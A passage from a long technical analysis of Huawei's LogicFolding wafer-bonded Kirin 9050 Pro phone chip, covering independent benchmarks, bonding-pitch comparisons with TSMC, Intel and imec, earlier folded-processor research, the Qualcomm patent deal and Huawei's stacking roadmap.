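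Temperature is the largest gap in the evidence. According to ChinaXiv, the September paper contains measurements of both power and temperature. Wallstreetcn reports Tingbo He's argument that transistor temperature and hot spots matter more than total heat, but neither Wallstreetcn's account nor Zhou's gives any transistor temperatures. Zhou says the folded chip runs cooler than its predecessor, but supports this with power figures. Lower power at equal performance means less total heat, but it doesn't show how hot the hottest point on the lower tier gets.

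Huawei also compared the processor cores at a mild 25 degrees Celsius. A phone in the sun, or one charging while it runs a game, starts much closer to its temperature limit.

### How the chip performs in independent tests

Geekerwan tested the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate XT 2 soon after the phone went on sale in September. The table gives the Geekbench 7 results, as 快科技 reports them. The single-core score measures one core, and the multi-core score measures all of them together.

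| Chip | Single-core | Multi-core |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro (2025) | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 (2024) | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro (2026) | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro (2023) | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 (2023) | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro (2025) | 1,596 | 6,802 |

The new chip is 14% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro on a single core and 20% faster on all cores. The single-core gain is almost the same as the increase in clock speed. *麒麟9050Pro正式发布，意味着什么？*, a personal column on the launch by 前HR随笔 (2026), gives much larger gains of 24% and 52%. The 24% is at least consistent with Huawei's power figures, because a 12.7% faster clock and about 10% more work per tick would together produce that gain. Geekerwan's scores don't show the extra work per tick.

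The reason may be the test. 快科技 explains that Geekbench 7 had not yet been adapted to Huawei's operating system, HarmonyOS, which limited the clock speeds of the large and medium cores during the test. The thin three-part phone also left little room for cooling. Geekerwan estimated that the chip's real performance was about 10 to 15% higher than its scores. With that correction, the single-core gain would be 25 to 31%, which would support Huawei's figure, but the multi-core gain would reach only 38%. If the old chip was restricted in the same way, correcting only the new chip's scores would exaggerate the improvement.

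Even the more generous correction, 15%, would raise the Kirin's single-core score to only about 2,085 points. Apple's A19 Pro would still be 64% faster, and the A17 Pro, from 2023, 31% faster. The gap is much smaller in multi-core speed, because Huawei can make up for slower cores by using more of them. iXBT.com's *Недооценённый прорыв* (2026) reports that the Kirin had overtaken the A17 Pro on Geekbench but remained far behind the A20 Pro, Apple's newest phone chip. In Geekerwan's results, the Kirin beats the A17 Pro only on the multi-core score.

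The research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei is now about three years behind Apple, down from about four, according to IT之家. The multi-core scores fit that estimate, but in single-core performance, which many everyday tasks depend on, Huawei is still more than three years behind.

The folded chip did best on efficiency. Geekerwan found that its multi-core performance at each power level was almost the same as that of the Dimensity 9400, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre-class process. If other laboratories confirm this, it will be the most impressive result for LogicFolding so far, because the Kirin's transistors are several generations older. But with a single core running fast, the Dimensity scores 39% higher.

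Apple's chips still use much less energy per task. In the best case, the folded core would need 2.7 watts to match the old core's performance, well over twice the power of Apple's 1-watt small cores.

In games, the chip matched the full frame rate of Qualcomm's 2024 Snapdragon 8 Elite and used noticeably less power, according to 快科技, which gives no wattages. But most phone games limit the frame rate, so when both chips reach the limit, the game doesn't show which has faster graphics. On a demanding graphics test, Notebookcheck placed the planar Kirin 9030 Pro close to Google's Tensor G6, which peaked at about 1,200 points and roughly 6 watts. The Snapdragon 8 Elite reached about 2,550 points at 9.5 watts. Huawei's November figure of 40% more graphics performance would take the Kirin to about 1,700, still a third below the Qualcomm chip. The Kirin can therefore run a capped game efficiently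 even though its maximum graphics speed is much lower.

Geekerwan measured 67.7 TOPS on the AI unit, very close to Huawei's claimed theoretical maximum of 70. This confirms the larger unit's speed but not the 66% power saving, because 快科技 reports no power measurement for the unit.

The published tests don't establish how the chip behaves under sustained load. Rival chips also draw more power than a phone can cool for long. Notebookcheck reports about 19 watts at full processor load for Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 and 12 watts for Apple's A19 Pro. Such chips have to slow down after a few minutes, and efficiency then matters more than peak speed, which could help the Kirin. But the Kirin's hot spots could force it to slow down sooner, even at a lower total power. A reviewer could test this by running the same heavy task for half an hour on the Kirin 9030 Pro and the Kirin 9050 Pro,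 in phones with similar cooling, and recording the clock speed, power and temperature throughout.

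## How does LogicFolding compare with other ways of stacking chips?

AMD, Intel and the large memory makers sold stacked chips for years before Huawei did. The companies' methods differ mainly in how finely they divide a circuit. If each die holds a complete processor or memory, a few thousand connections between dies can be enough, and signals can take several clock cycles to cross them. Splitting a single block between dies takes far more connections, and signals have to cross in a fraction of a cycle.

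### Whole dies side by side, and stacks of memory

Of these methods, 2.5D packaging divides a system into the largest pieces. Whole dies sit side by side on a carrier, and solder balls around 40 micrometres apart connect them to its wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips of 2024 join two dies this way, through a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. Each die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, so Nvidia could not have made the pair as a single die. The manufacturer can also test each die before putting it in the package.

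A signal may travel a millimetre or more from one die to the next, and the circuits at both ends need time to send and receive it. Designers therefore put the boundary between dies where a delay of several cycles does little harm. The wires inside each die stay as long as before. LogicFolding shortens those wires, so a company could use both methods in one product.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks up to 16 dies of DRAM, which computers use as main memory. Through-silicon vias carry signals through each die, and small solder balls usually join it to the next. An AI chip normally has several of these stacks beside it in a 2.5D package. Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as before.

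SemiAnalysis reports from the 2026 ISSCC chip conference that Samsung made room for HBM4's extra vias by moving to a DRAM process with smaller memory cells. Samsung also raised the speed of each connection from 7.8 to 9.4 gigabits per second by compensating for mismatches that were using up its timing margin. At that speed, 2,048 connections carry about 2.4 terabytes per second.

HBM gains capacity and bandwidth by placing a lot of memory close to the processor. But each DRAM die keeps complete memory arrays with their own sense amplifiers, so stacking doesn't shorten the arrays' word lines and bit lines.

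### A cache or a base die under the processor

AMD's 3D V-Cache, on sale since 2022, adds a 64-megabyte SRAM die to an eight-core processor die, tripling the level 3 cache from 32 to 96 megabytes. AMD bonds the dies with SoIC, TSMC's version of hybrid bonding. The wires inside the cores stay the same length, but the cores fetch data from main memory less often, and AMD measured an average gain of about 15% in games as a result. In 2024 AMD moved the cache die underneath the processor die so that heat from the cores could reach the cooler more directly. Huawei arranged the Kirin 9050 Pro in the same order.

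AMD's AI accelerators go further by stacking complete compute dies on larger base dies. The MI300X of 2023 has eight compute dies on four base dies, in a 2.5D package with eight stacks of HBM. The later MI350X's base dies hold cache, input/output circuits, the on-chip network and capacitors that steady the power supply, according to Ahmad and Wagner. AMD makes the MI450X's compute dies on a newer process than its base, so it pays for the newest process only where it helps most.

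Intel's server processor Clearwater Forest has a similar structure. It has twelve compute dies with 24 cores each, made on Intel's 18A process. These sit on three base dies made on the older Intel 3 process. Intel joins them with Foveros Direct, its own form of hybrid bonding, and puts the level 3 cache in the base dies.

The Kirin 9050 Pro also has its computing circuits above and its cache and input/output circuits below, but it splits each core between the two layers, so a core has to cross the bond to reach even its fastest cache. AMD's and Intel's compute dies keep their own level 1 and level 2 caches, so only slower traffic crosses the bond.

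### Blocks and cells split between tiers

Ahmad and Wagner drew this distinction between LogicFolding and AMD's products in June 2026. They wrote that Huawei would split a single logic block across dies to shorten critical paths and reduce buffers, instead of only adding cache or moving input/output circuits elsewhere.

A block split by module needs connections only where the modules meet, while one split cell by cell may need them anywhere. The teardowns suggest that Huawei divided most of the Kirin 9050 Pro by module and may have divided some critical paths more finely.

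Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips, introduced its Bow processor in 2022, an early example of bonding whole wafers for a high-performance processor. It also used TSMC's technology. Graphcore reported up to 40% more performance and 16% better efficiency than its previous chip, with the logic on the same 7-nanometre-class process. But the second wafer held capacitors to steady the power supply and no logic gates, so no critical path ran through both wafers. Bow shows that a second wafer can raise the clock speed without shortening any wires. A better power supply could also explain part of the Kirin's gain, but Huawei has not separated this effect from that of shorter wires.

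### Transistors built on top of one another

In monolithic 3D, the sequential method that Tingbo He rejects for now, the factory builds the second layer of transistors directly on the first, so it needs no bonding. Lithography can align the new layer to within a few nanometres, so the vertical connections can be far smaller than bonded pads.

A team led by Stanford University presented a monolithic chip at the IEDM conference in December 2025. According to *Two Ways to Go Vertical*, a trackr.live blog post that compares the chip with LogicFolding, the American foundry SkyWater made it on an old 90/130-nanometre process. The upper tiers contain carbon nanotube transistors and memory that stores bits as changes in electrical resistance. SkyWater built these tiers at 415 degrees Celsius or less to protect the silicon transistors underneath. The prototype had about four times the throughput of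 a comparable planar chip, and simulated designs with more tiers had about twelve times the throughput.

Part of the gain comes from memory arrays whose sense amplifiers directly drive the logic above and below them. Huawei could not copy this design at its present pitch because the Kirin has too few bonded pads above each array to connect the individual bit lines. The Stanford chip targets AI tasks that spend most of their time waiting for memory, so the method would not necessarily make a phone processor four times as fast. Manufacturers also have yet to show that they can make carbon nanotube transistors consistently in large volumes.

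trackr.live considered Stanford's evidence much stronger than Huawei's, because at the time Huawei had only made announcements. That gap has narrowed since Geekerwan and others examined a folded chip from a phone on sale in shops.

*M3D-FLOW* (2026) proposes a similar approach for DRAM in an AI accelerator. The factory would build the memory layers one after another on a single wafer, then join the stack to a logic die by hybrid bonding. This would avoid HBM's through-silicon vias. The paper cites energy use of 0.3 to 0.88 picojoules per bit for the bonded link, whereas HBM uses several picojoules per bit.

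The complementary FET, or CFET, divides a circuit the most finely. A logic gate uses two types of transistor, which normally lie side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other. In theory this could nearly halve the area of a standard cell, though the contacts to the lower transistor use up some of the space saved. In 2023 Intel demonstrated a working CFET inverter, the simplest logic gate, with a gate pitch of 60 nanometres, and TSMC followed with one at 48 nanometres in 2024. Chipmakers don't expect CFETs in products before the 2030s.

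A CFET would shorten wires by making every cell smaller. Designers wouldn't have to choose a tier for each gate, so their software could treat the result as an ordinary chip with smaller cells. Huawei needs new software because a cell can go on either of its two tiers. However, CFETs require finer manufacturing than today's leading processes, so they offer little help to a company without EUV machines. If Huawei ever gained access to CFETs, it could fold chips made with them too.

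### How much closer together are Huawei's connections?

gentic.news' *Huawei Hits 1.5µm Bond Pitch in Kirin 2026 Chips, Beats TSMC*, an AI-written summary of a SemiAnalysis post, gives a pitch of 6 micrometres for TSMC's SoIC and 9 for Intel's Foveros Direct. Both figures match what the manufacturers have presented. Intel gave 9 micrometres when it described Clearwater Forest at the Hot Chips conference in 2025, and TSMC's roadmap put SoIC at 6 micrometres from the same year.

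The number of connections in a given area depends on the square of the pitch, so Huawei's advantage is

(6 / 1.5)² = 16 over TSMC

(9 / 1.5)² = 36 over Intel

gentic.news gives "16-36x" as the lead over TSMC alone, which is a mistake. Only the 16 applies to TSMC.

| Connection | Pitch in micrometres | Connections per mm² | Compared with the Kirin 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder balls, typical | 40 | 625 | 1/710 |
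| Intel Foveros Direct | 9 | 12,300 | 1/36 |
| TSMC SoIC | 6 | 27,800 | 1/16 |
| TSMC SoIC, for products of 2030 | 4.5 | 49,400 | 1/9 |
| Huawei, Kirin 2026 | 1.5 | 444,000 | 1 |
| Huawei, Kirin 2027 test silicon | 1 | 1 million | 2.3 |
| Huawei's aim within three years | 0.72 | 1.9 million | 4.3 |
| Huawei's later aim | 0.48 | 4.3 million | 9.8 |
| imec, research wafers | 0.25 | 16 million | 36 |

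In her September paper, Tingbo He makes a comparison slightly more favourable to Huawei. She says the connections in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips are about 10 micrometres apart, which would make Huawei's 44 times as dense. The 10-micrometre figure is reasonable for Foveros Direct and earlier versions of TSMC's SoIC, but it is out of date for the current version of SoIC.

The gear ratio is the bonding pitch divided by the pitch of the top metal wires. At a wire pitch of 720 nanometres, it is about 8 for SoIC and 12.5 for Foveros Direct, far above the limit of about 3 for dividing a circuit cell by cell. TSMC's customers can put a large cache or a complete compute die on a base die at these bonding pitches, but if they folded a core's logic gate by gate, long detours to the nearest pads would cancel much of the benefit.

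Huawei's 16-fold lead in connections doesn't mean it has 16 times as many signals, because only 10 to 15% of its pads carry them, or about 41,000 to 62,000 per square millimetre on average. That is about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many as SoIC would have if every SoIC connection carried a signal. Huawei's real lead is larger because SoIC also uses some connections for power, but TSMC doesn't publish a general figure for that share.

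AMD's SoIC products are built by placing tested dies individually, whereas Huawei bonds whole wafers. Tingbo He argues that placing dies evolved from chip packaging and is still accurate only to about a micrometre. Wafer bonding can build on the much higher precision of a chip factory, where lithography machines align layers to within a few nanometres. She writes that Huawei reached its pitch with "40-nm tooling", apparently meaning equipment from the 40-nanometre generation, which was current around 2010. If so, fine-pitch bonding needs much less advanced machines than making fine-pitch transistors does, and export controls affect it less.

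Futurum Group adds that Huawei has to make bonding work in only one tightly controlled design, while TSMC and Intel have to serve dozens of customers with different needs. Even so, it considers Huawei's figures more aggressive than anything TSMC or Intel has shown in volume production.

If both companies keep to their plans, Huawei's lead will grow. Its connections would be 0.72 micrometres apart in about 2029, while TSMC's would be 4.5 micrometres apart in products of 2030. Huawei would then have 39 times as many connections per square millimetre. TSMC's schedule has slipped. In 2024 it planned to reach 3 micrometres in 2027. Finer bonding may have proved difficult, or TSMC's customers may not have been asking for it.

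### Cameras and flash memory came first

Sony mass-produced wafers bonded at a fine pitch before Huawei did. It used them in camera sensors, including one in Samsung's Galaxy S7 phone of 2016. One wafer held the light-sensitive pixels and the other held the circuits that process their signals. The copper pads under the pixels were about 6 micrometres apart, the pitch that TSMC's SoIC offers now. By 2020 Sony's researchers were studying the effects of misalignment at a pitch of 1 micrometre.

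Makers of flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, adopted the method next. In 2018 the Chinese company YMTC introduced Xtacking, a process that makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two. The control circuits are therefore not exposed to the heat needed to make the cells. China had several years of experience with mass-produced hybrid bonding before the Kirin 9050 Pro, though it is not known whether Huawei's suppliers drew on YMTC's work.

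Sensors and flash memory tolerate faults better than a processor. A camera can fill in a dead pixel from its neighbours, and a flash chip has spare blocks. Both produce much less heat per square millimetre than a processor core, and few of their signals have to cross the bond within a third of a nanosecond. Huawei's contribution was to use this kind of bonding for fast logic, where one faulty signal connection can disable a core unless a spare can replace it.

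imec has gone much further in the laboratory, from a pitch of 400 nanometres in 2023 to 250 in 2025. Its lead over Huawei in connections per area is 36-fold, as large as Huawei's over Intel. Samsung also presented hybrid bonding for logic at a pitch of 4 micrometres, according to SemiAnalysis's coverage of the 2022 IEDM conference. *M3D-FLOW* gives 1 to 3 micrometres as the range for hybrid bonding, with up to 110,000 connections per square millimetre, which corresponds to a pitch of 3 micrometres. Huawei's lead is therefore in mass-produced logic and does not extend to research.

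### Earlier designs for folded processors

Intel studied a folded processor twenty years before the Kirin. Bryan Black and colleagues published the results in 2006 as *Die Stacking (3D) Microarchitecture*. They rearranged the blocks of a Pentium 4-class desktop processor on two dies bonded face to face and simulated the stacked processor's speed, power and temperature.

The planar processor spent whole clock cycles moving data. Data from the level 1 cache, for example, had to travel past other circuits to reach the arithmetic units. Intel's engineers put the cache and the arithmetic units on separate, overlapping dies, which halved the distance and saved a cycle. The unit for calculations with fractions was also far from the registers that supplied its data, and stacking them saved two cycles. In total, the engineers removed about a quarter of the processor's pipeline stages, the steps into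 which it divides each instruction.

The simulated processor was 15% faster than the planar chip and used 15% less power, partly because it needed fewer repeaters and a smaller clock network. But its hottest point was 14 degrees Celsius hotter. When Black and colleagues lowered the voltage and clock speed until the temperatures matched, the processor was still 8% faster and used 34% less power. Huawei likewise used the time saved by folding to lower the voltage. Intel's design put the level 1 cache over the arithmetic units, and the Kirin reverses that order.

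Intel moved whole blocks, but in 2007 Kiran Puttaswamy and Gabriel Loh of Georgia Tech simulated a processor with its blocks split across four dies, each holding 16 bits of the 64-bit data path. Most numbers in a program are small, so the lowest 16 bits change most often, and Puttaswamy and Loh put those on the die nearest the cooler. Compared with a planar processor, theirs had a 48% faster clock and used 20% less power, but its hottest point was 12 degrees hotter.

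Another Georgia Tech group, led by Sung Kyu Lim, developed detailed layouts for such chips. In 2014, Moongon Jung, Lim and colleagues used the term "block folding" for splitting a single block between two dies. They started from OpenSPARC T2, an eight-core server processor whose design is public. After moving whole blocks to a second die, they split large blocks that used a lot of power and had many long wires. They developed a way to place the connections between two dies bonded face to face. Their layouts used up to 20.3% less power than the planar version at the same speed.

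Lim's group then adapted ordinary design software for the task. Cascade2D, which it developed with engineers from the processor designer Arm in 2016, represents both tiers as one flat layout, with dummy wires in place of the vertical connections, so the software can optimize a path that uses both tiers as if it were on one. Macro-3D, from 2020, does something similar for a memory die bonded to a logic die. *CU-3D* (2026), which presents a design flow for 3D chips and was funded from Hong Kong, still cites both methods.

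| Study | Design | Result against a planar version |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2006 | Desktop processor, whole blocks on two dies | 15% faster and 15% less power |
| Puttaswamy and Loh, 2007 | Processor with data path split across four dies | 48% faster clock and 20% less power |
| Lim's group, 2014 | Eight-core server processor, folded blocks | Up to 20% less power at equal speed |
| Lim's group and Arm, 2016 | Small Arm core, monolithic 3D | Up to 25% faster, or 20% less power |
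| Lim's group, 2020 | Multi-core processor, memory die on logic die | 20 to 28% faster and 3 to 4% less power |
| Huawei, 2026 | Fastest core of a phone chip | 13% faster clock, or 23% less power on Geekbench 6 |

All the results except Huawei's come from simulations or computer layouts. They cover different processors and manufacturing processes, so the rows can't be ranked. But they make Huawei's more modest figures easier to believe. In 2014 and 2016, Lim's group found that a second tier can save about a fifth of the power at equal speed, close to the 23% on Geekbench 6. Huawei's internal figure of 41% is about twice Lim's, which suggests that it reflects other improvements or an unusually favourable test.

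The 2020 result shows that moving memory to a second die can make a processor more than 20% faster without folding any logic. Huawei could therefore have raised the Kirin's clock speed by 13% without folding logic cell by cell.

imec's CMOS 2.0, a research programme from the early 2020s, resembles LogicFolding most closely as a plan for whole chips. Chipmakers now use one process for every circuit on a die, which is a compromise. imec proposes dividing a system-on-chip into several layers, each with transistors suited to its task. One layer might have large transistors for the fastest logic, another small ones for dense logic and a third only memory, with power arriving from the back of the stack. This would need connections between layers almost as fine as the wiring inside a chip. imec has demonstrated some of them, including its 250-nanometre bond and conductors through thinned silicon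 at a pitch of 120 nanometres, but it has not built a complete CMOS 2.0 processor.

imec wants to combine the best available processes, while Huawei wants to get more from an old one. But if the Kirin uses N+3 for computing and N+2 for memory, as teardowns indicate, Huawei is already selling a simple version of imec's idea.

### Is LogicFolding new?

Hutcheson, writing for TechInsights a week after the keynote, said Huawei had "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". He named IBM and imec as earlier developers of stacked logic. Caixin called the technique "not entirely new" and compared it to SoIC, which TSMC announced in 2018, but noted Huawei's emphasis on design changes that reduce delay.

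SemiAnalysis was more impressed, and its post, as summarized by gentic.news, credits Huawei with a large lead over both TSMC and Intel in bonding pitch. Ahmad and Wagner, also of SemiAnalysis, call LogicFolding "an aggressive 3D stacking approach". They don't treat τ scaling as a new idea either, and say it is known outside Huawei as system-technology co-optimization, which means designing the manufacturing process and the whole product together. Tingbo He lists the same term as a keyword in her September paper.

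Hutcheson was writing mainly about the idea and SemiAnalysis about its execution, so their judgements conflict less than they appear to. Hutcheson is right about the idea, since Intel had simulated a folded processor by 2006 and Lim's group had described block folding by 2014, and both reported the shorter wires and lower power that Huawei now reports.

"Advanced packaging" is a less accurate label for what Huawei did. Packaging traditionally begins after a factory has finished the wafers, and packaging engineers treat each die as a fixed component. Tingbo He describes bonding as a step in making the device, which seems fair for this chip. The factory bonds the wafers before cutting them, and the designers can't complete the timing of one die without the other. Neither half of the Kirin would work alone, whereas AMD can sell the same processor die with or without V-Cache.

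Huawei's strongest claim to novelty is that it sells a phone processor with connections 1.5 micrometres apart and with a core and its level 1 cache on different dies. No earlier commercial processor appears to have had both features. The claim is weakest for cell-by-cell folding, because researchers had already produced such layouts on computers and nobody outside Huawei has yet found it on a large scale in the chip.

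Hutcheson called the progress of China's design software the biggest unknown and said the industry behind it "could be a major disruptive force". Software that can divide a commercial processor between tiers would be a larger achievement than the bonding alone, since Western chipmakers have had access to hybrid bonding for years without using it this way.

### What did Qualcomm license?

On 5 October 2026, Huawei and the American chip designer Qualcomm announced a multi-year agreement to license each other's patents, which briefly seemed to settle the dispute in Huawei's favour. The agreement covers 5G, computing, AI and networking, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* (2026). Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents if regulators approve.

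Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reported the same day that Qualcomm would license the patents behind LogicFolding. It cited a Huawei spokesperson on the scope of the deal and said the agreement helped to validate Huawei's chipmaking.

Qualcomm rejected that account a day later. According to IT之家, a spokesperson said that reports linking the agreement to LogicFolding were "not accurate" and that describing Qualcomm as the net payer was also wrong. Qualcomm then published the statement on its website. It confirmed the purchase of some Huawei patents outside cellular technology but kept the terms confidential.

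The licence may still cover some LogicFolding patents, since a broad cross-licence usually includes whole categories of patents, and Huawei's would include computing. Qualcomm's denial leaves unclear whether the agreement excludes the LogicFolding patents or whether they played no part in the negotiations. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reports that the two companies already had a long-term licensing relationship in the 4G era. It was fairly one-sided at first and gradually became cross-licensing as Huawei built up its 5G patents, so there was an ordinary reason for a new agreement.

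Even an explicit licence for LogicFolding would be weak evidence of how well it works. Companies often license patents to avoid lawsuits, including patents on methods they never use. A licence also doesn't normally include the design software or factory experience needed to make a folded chip. Qualcomm has no factories for such processors, so it would need a manufacturer that could bond logic wafers at a much finer pitch than TSMC's SoIC offers. An announcement by Qualcomm of its own folded processor would be much better evidence that companies outside Huawei have confidence in the method.

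### Why other companies have not folded their logic

A company that can buy a newer process usually gets more from it than from adding a second tier. Press estimates put the price of a TSMC wafer at about $10,000 for the 7-nanometre class and $20,000 for the 3-nanometre class. For $20,000, a customer could buy either two N6 wafers to stack or one N3 wafer.

| | Two N6 wafers, stacked | One N3 wafer |
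|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $20,000 plus bonding | $20,000 |
| Transistors per mm² of footprint (Bohr's measure) | Up to 215 million | 215 million |
| Power at equal speed | Perhaps a fifth lower, from shorter wires | Roughly half, from better transistors |

The power figure for N3 combines TSMC's own claims that power falls by about 30% from the 7- to the 5-nanometre class and by about a third from 5 to 3 nanometres. The N3 chip also needs no bonding or new design software, and only one die has to work. The choice was easy for most of TSMC's customers, but Huawei cannot buy N3, so it has to compare folding with a further SMIC process that would be slow and expensive to develop.

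The same reasoning explains why Intel did not need to turn its 2006 study into a product. It was already moving from 90-nanometre to 65-nanometre transistors and had 45-nanometre ones ready the following year. Each move made its processors denser and more efficient without a second wafer. A desktop processor also uses over 100 watts, so an extra 14 degrees at the hottest point was a serious problem.

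When companies with access to leading processes stack chips, they tend to choose the divisions that bring the most benefit for the least redesign. Putting a large cache or a base die under a finished compute die lets them use cheaper silicon for memory and input/output circuits. They can also test the dies before stacking them, which saves more money as dies get larger. Futurum Group notes that SoIC is already in high-volume production for AMD's latest server processors and will be the basis of Nvidia's next generation of AI chips. Splitting the cores between dies as well would tie both dies to a single design and require software that the main American suppliers don't yet sell.

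Caixin reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Huawei's approach is sound but no threat to TSMC, because TSMC has worked on stacking for a decade. Huang depends on TSMC for Nvidia's chips, so he has reason to praise it. His argument is still reasonable for coarse stacking, where TSMC has far more experience, but it is less convincing for fine-pitch wafer bonding of logic, where TSMC has no comparable product.

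The case for waiting for a newer process is also getting weaker as new processes become more expensive. Press estimates put a TSMC N2 wafer at around $30,000, 50% more than an N3 wafer, while Ahmad and Wagner's figures imply that N2 is only about 14% denser. On those numbers, each N2 transistor costs about 30% more than an N3 transistor, although it uses less power. A second tier of older transistors may therefore look attractive even to companies that can buy anything TSMC sells.

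## Can the method extend to more layers and to AI accelerators?

Huawei plans to keep folding its best phone chips every year until at least 2031, but it does not expect to fold an AI accelerator until about 2030. Its Ascend accelerators, which are large chips for training and running AI models, use far more power than a phone chip and are harder to make without defects.

### The phone roadmap

The clock speed figures through 2029 come from Tingbo He's May paper. The figures for 2030 and 2031 come from the July version, as reported by 潘 (2026) in *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚”*.

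| Chip | Fastest core | Bonding pitch | Vertical connections | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 2026 | 3.1 GHz | 1.5 micrometres | About 50 million | On sale |
| Kirin 2027 | 3.39 GHz | 1 micrometre | Over 100 million | Test silicon |
| Kirin 2028 | 3.71 GHz | Not given | Not given | Design only, in the 2026 papers |
| Kirin 2029 | 4 GHz | Not given | Not given | Design only, in the 2026 papers |
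| Chip of 2030 | 4.3 GHz | Not given | Not given | Target |
| Chip of 2031 | Over 5 GHz | Not given | Not given | Target |

According to TrendForce, Huawei also plans a pitch of 720 nanometres within three years, with over 200 million connections. A die the size of the current one would fit about 230 million connections at that pitch, which is consistent with that plan.

Shorter wires alone probably can't deliver these clock speeds. A clock cycle lasted 364 picoseconds on the planar Kirin 9030 Pro. At 4 gigahertz, it would last 250 picoseconds, 31% less. Even if Huawei shortened every wire on the critical path by 70%, as it says it has done for some, it would reach 4 gigahertz only if wires with repeaters had caused about 45% of the planar delay, and 5 gigahertz only if they had caused about 64%. Huawei will probably also need faster transistors, a redesigned core or a higher voltage.

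Tingbo He also expects the efficiency of Kirin chips in typical use to more than double within three to five years. A phone could have both improvements if it ran fast in short bursts and slowly the rest of the time. But a core can't use the same saved picoseconds to raise its clock speed and lower its voltage at the same time.

### What a finer pitch would allow

Zhou lists reducing the spacing between bonded pads from 720 to 480 nanometres among Huawei's priorities for the next five years. At 720 nanometres, the pads are already as close together as the top metal wires, so closer pads would help only if they connected to finer wires. Zhou writes that 480 nanometres would allow direct connections to the finest metal layers. That claim seems too strong, since the finest wires in the Kirin 9030 Pro are 32.5 nanometres apart. The middle layers, with wires 80 to 148 nanometres apart, are a more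 realistic goal.

Connecting the tiers at their lower wiring layers would shorten the vertical path. A signal now climbs through nearly all the wiring of one tier and descends through that of the other. If designers could leave out the thick upper layers, the signal would pass through less metal. But those layers also distribute power and the clock, so Huawei would have to move those functions elsewhere.

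Alignment would have to improve about threefold. If the pads are half as wide as the pitch, an error of 160 nanometres at a 480-nanometre pitch would leave the same share of each pad overlapping as an error of 500 nanometres does now. A temperature difference of 0.4 degrees between two 300-millimetre wafers would be enough to cause a 160-nanometre error at the edge. imec's 250-nanometre bond shows that such precision is possible in a laboratory, though not that a factory can achieve it on every wafer.

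### What a third tier needs

Tingbo He expects later chips to have three, four or more tiers. She gives no year for the first of them, and Xu Songyu declined to name a maximum number of tiers when reporters asked him in October. According to 雷峰网, he said the number would depend on what each phone needs.

One requirement for adding more tiers is bonding at a lower temperature. The factory heats the first two tiers to join them and must reheat them for every tier it adds. Each round can damage transistors and wiring or increase the stress between tiers. Cooler bonding would reduce the damage, but the copper pads would expand less. With 200 degrees of heating, a pad one micrometre thick grows by only 3.4 nanometres, a third less than with 300. The factory would have to polish the pads to a more exact depth to make sure they meet.

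The third tier also needs many more through-silicon vias. The first two tiers face each other, but a third must attach to the back of one of them, so every signal to or from it must pass through silicon. Huawei's vias have a pitch of just under 6 micrometres, about eight times that of the top metal wires. Dividing a circuit cell by cell requires a ratio of no more than three. With today's vias, a third tier could hold a cache or whole modules, but Huawei could not fold logic into it as finely as it does between the first two.

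Finer vias require thinner silicon. Imec's researchers reached a via pitch of 120 nanometres by thinning the wafer past the bottom of the shallow trenches that separate neighbouring transistors, according to the VLSI Symposium's summary of their work. That leaves almost no silicon under the transistors to spread their heat, which would make hot spots worse.

Huawei also plans to shorten the vias at the other end, so that they stop at M6, the sixth metal layer above the transistors, instead of one layer below the top of the wiring. Ordinary wiring would take over from there. Tingbo He says this would free over 30% of the wiring capacity in the upper layers.

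The geometry supports her figure for a chip packed with vias. Wires run in straight parallel tracks, so a via 1.5 micrometres wide every 6 micrometres blocks a quarter of them, or about 30% if each via needs a little clearance on each side. The Kirin 9050 Pro would gain much less, because its roughly 80,000 vias would be about 39 micrometres apart if spread evenly. The change therefore matters mainly for chips with more tiers.

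According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, US export controls cover some of the tools needed for these steps. Its study of Huawei's roadmap lists the machines that fill vias with copper as controlled, those that etch vias as partly controlled, and wafer bonders as unrestricted. Epoch AI concludes that the uncontrolled tools cover "exactly the two-layer stage". But the two-tier Kirin already has vias, so Huawei's suppliers have some way to etch and fill them. The controls are more likely to limit how many fine vias they can make and how reliably.

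Huawei might not need a third tier before 2031. Its density targets for 2026 to 2030 stay below the 310 million transistors per square millimetre that two full N+3 tiers could hold, and Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will spend those years folding more of each chip. The 2031 target of 400 million is harder to meet, because two tiers on SMIC's possible N+4 process would reach only about 374 million. Three tiers on N+3 could reach 462 million.

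### Huawei's argument about area and edge

For AI chips, Tingbo He is concerned with the connections along the computing die's edge as well as the wires inside the logic. In a typical accelerator, the computing die sits in the middle of a 2.5D package, with memory stacks and communication circuits along its sides. If the die has sides of length N, its computing capacity grows with N², but the number of connections along its edge grows only with N.

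In the example below, each side of a die doubles from 13 to 26 millimetres, while the design and the traffic per millimetre of edge stay the same. The numbers are illustrative. A PFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second.

| | 13 mm sides | 26 mm sides | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 169 mm² | 676 mm² | ×4 |
| Edge | 52 mm | 104 mm | ×2 |
| Computing capacity | 1 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | ×4 |
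| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | ×2 |
| Data per thousand calculations | 4 bytes | 2 bytes | ×½ |

A program that needs 4 bytes per thousand calculations would run only twice as fast on the larger die, and half of the computing circuits would sit idle.

How much this matters depends on the program. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to reread much of the model from memory for each new word or part of a word, so the edge is a serious limit. When the chip multiplies large matrices, as in training, more cache can make up for this limit. The larger die has room for four times as much cache, so it can work on blocks of numbers that are twice as wide and use each number twice as often. It then needs only half as much data per calculation, which is exactly what its edge can supply.

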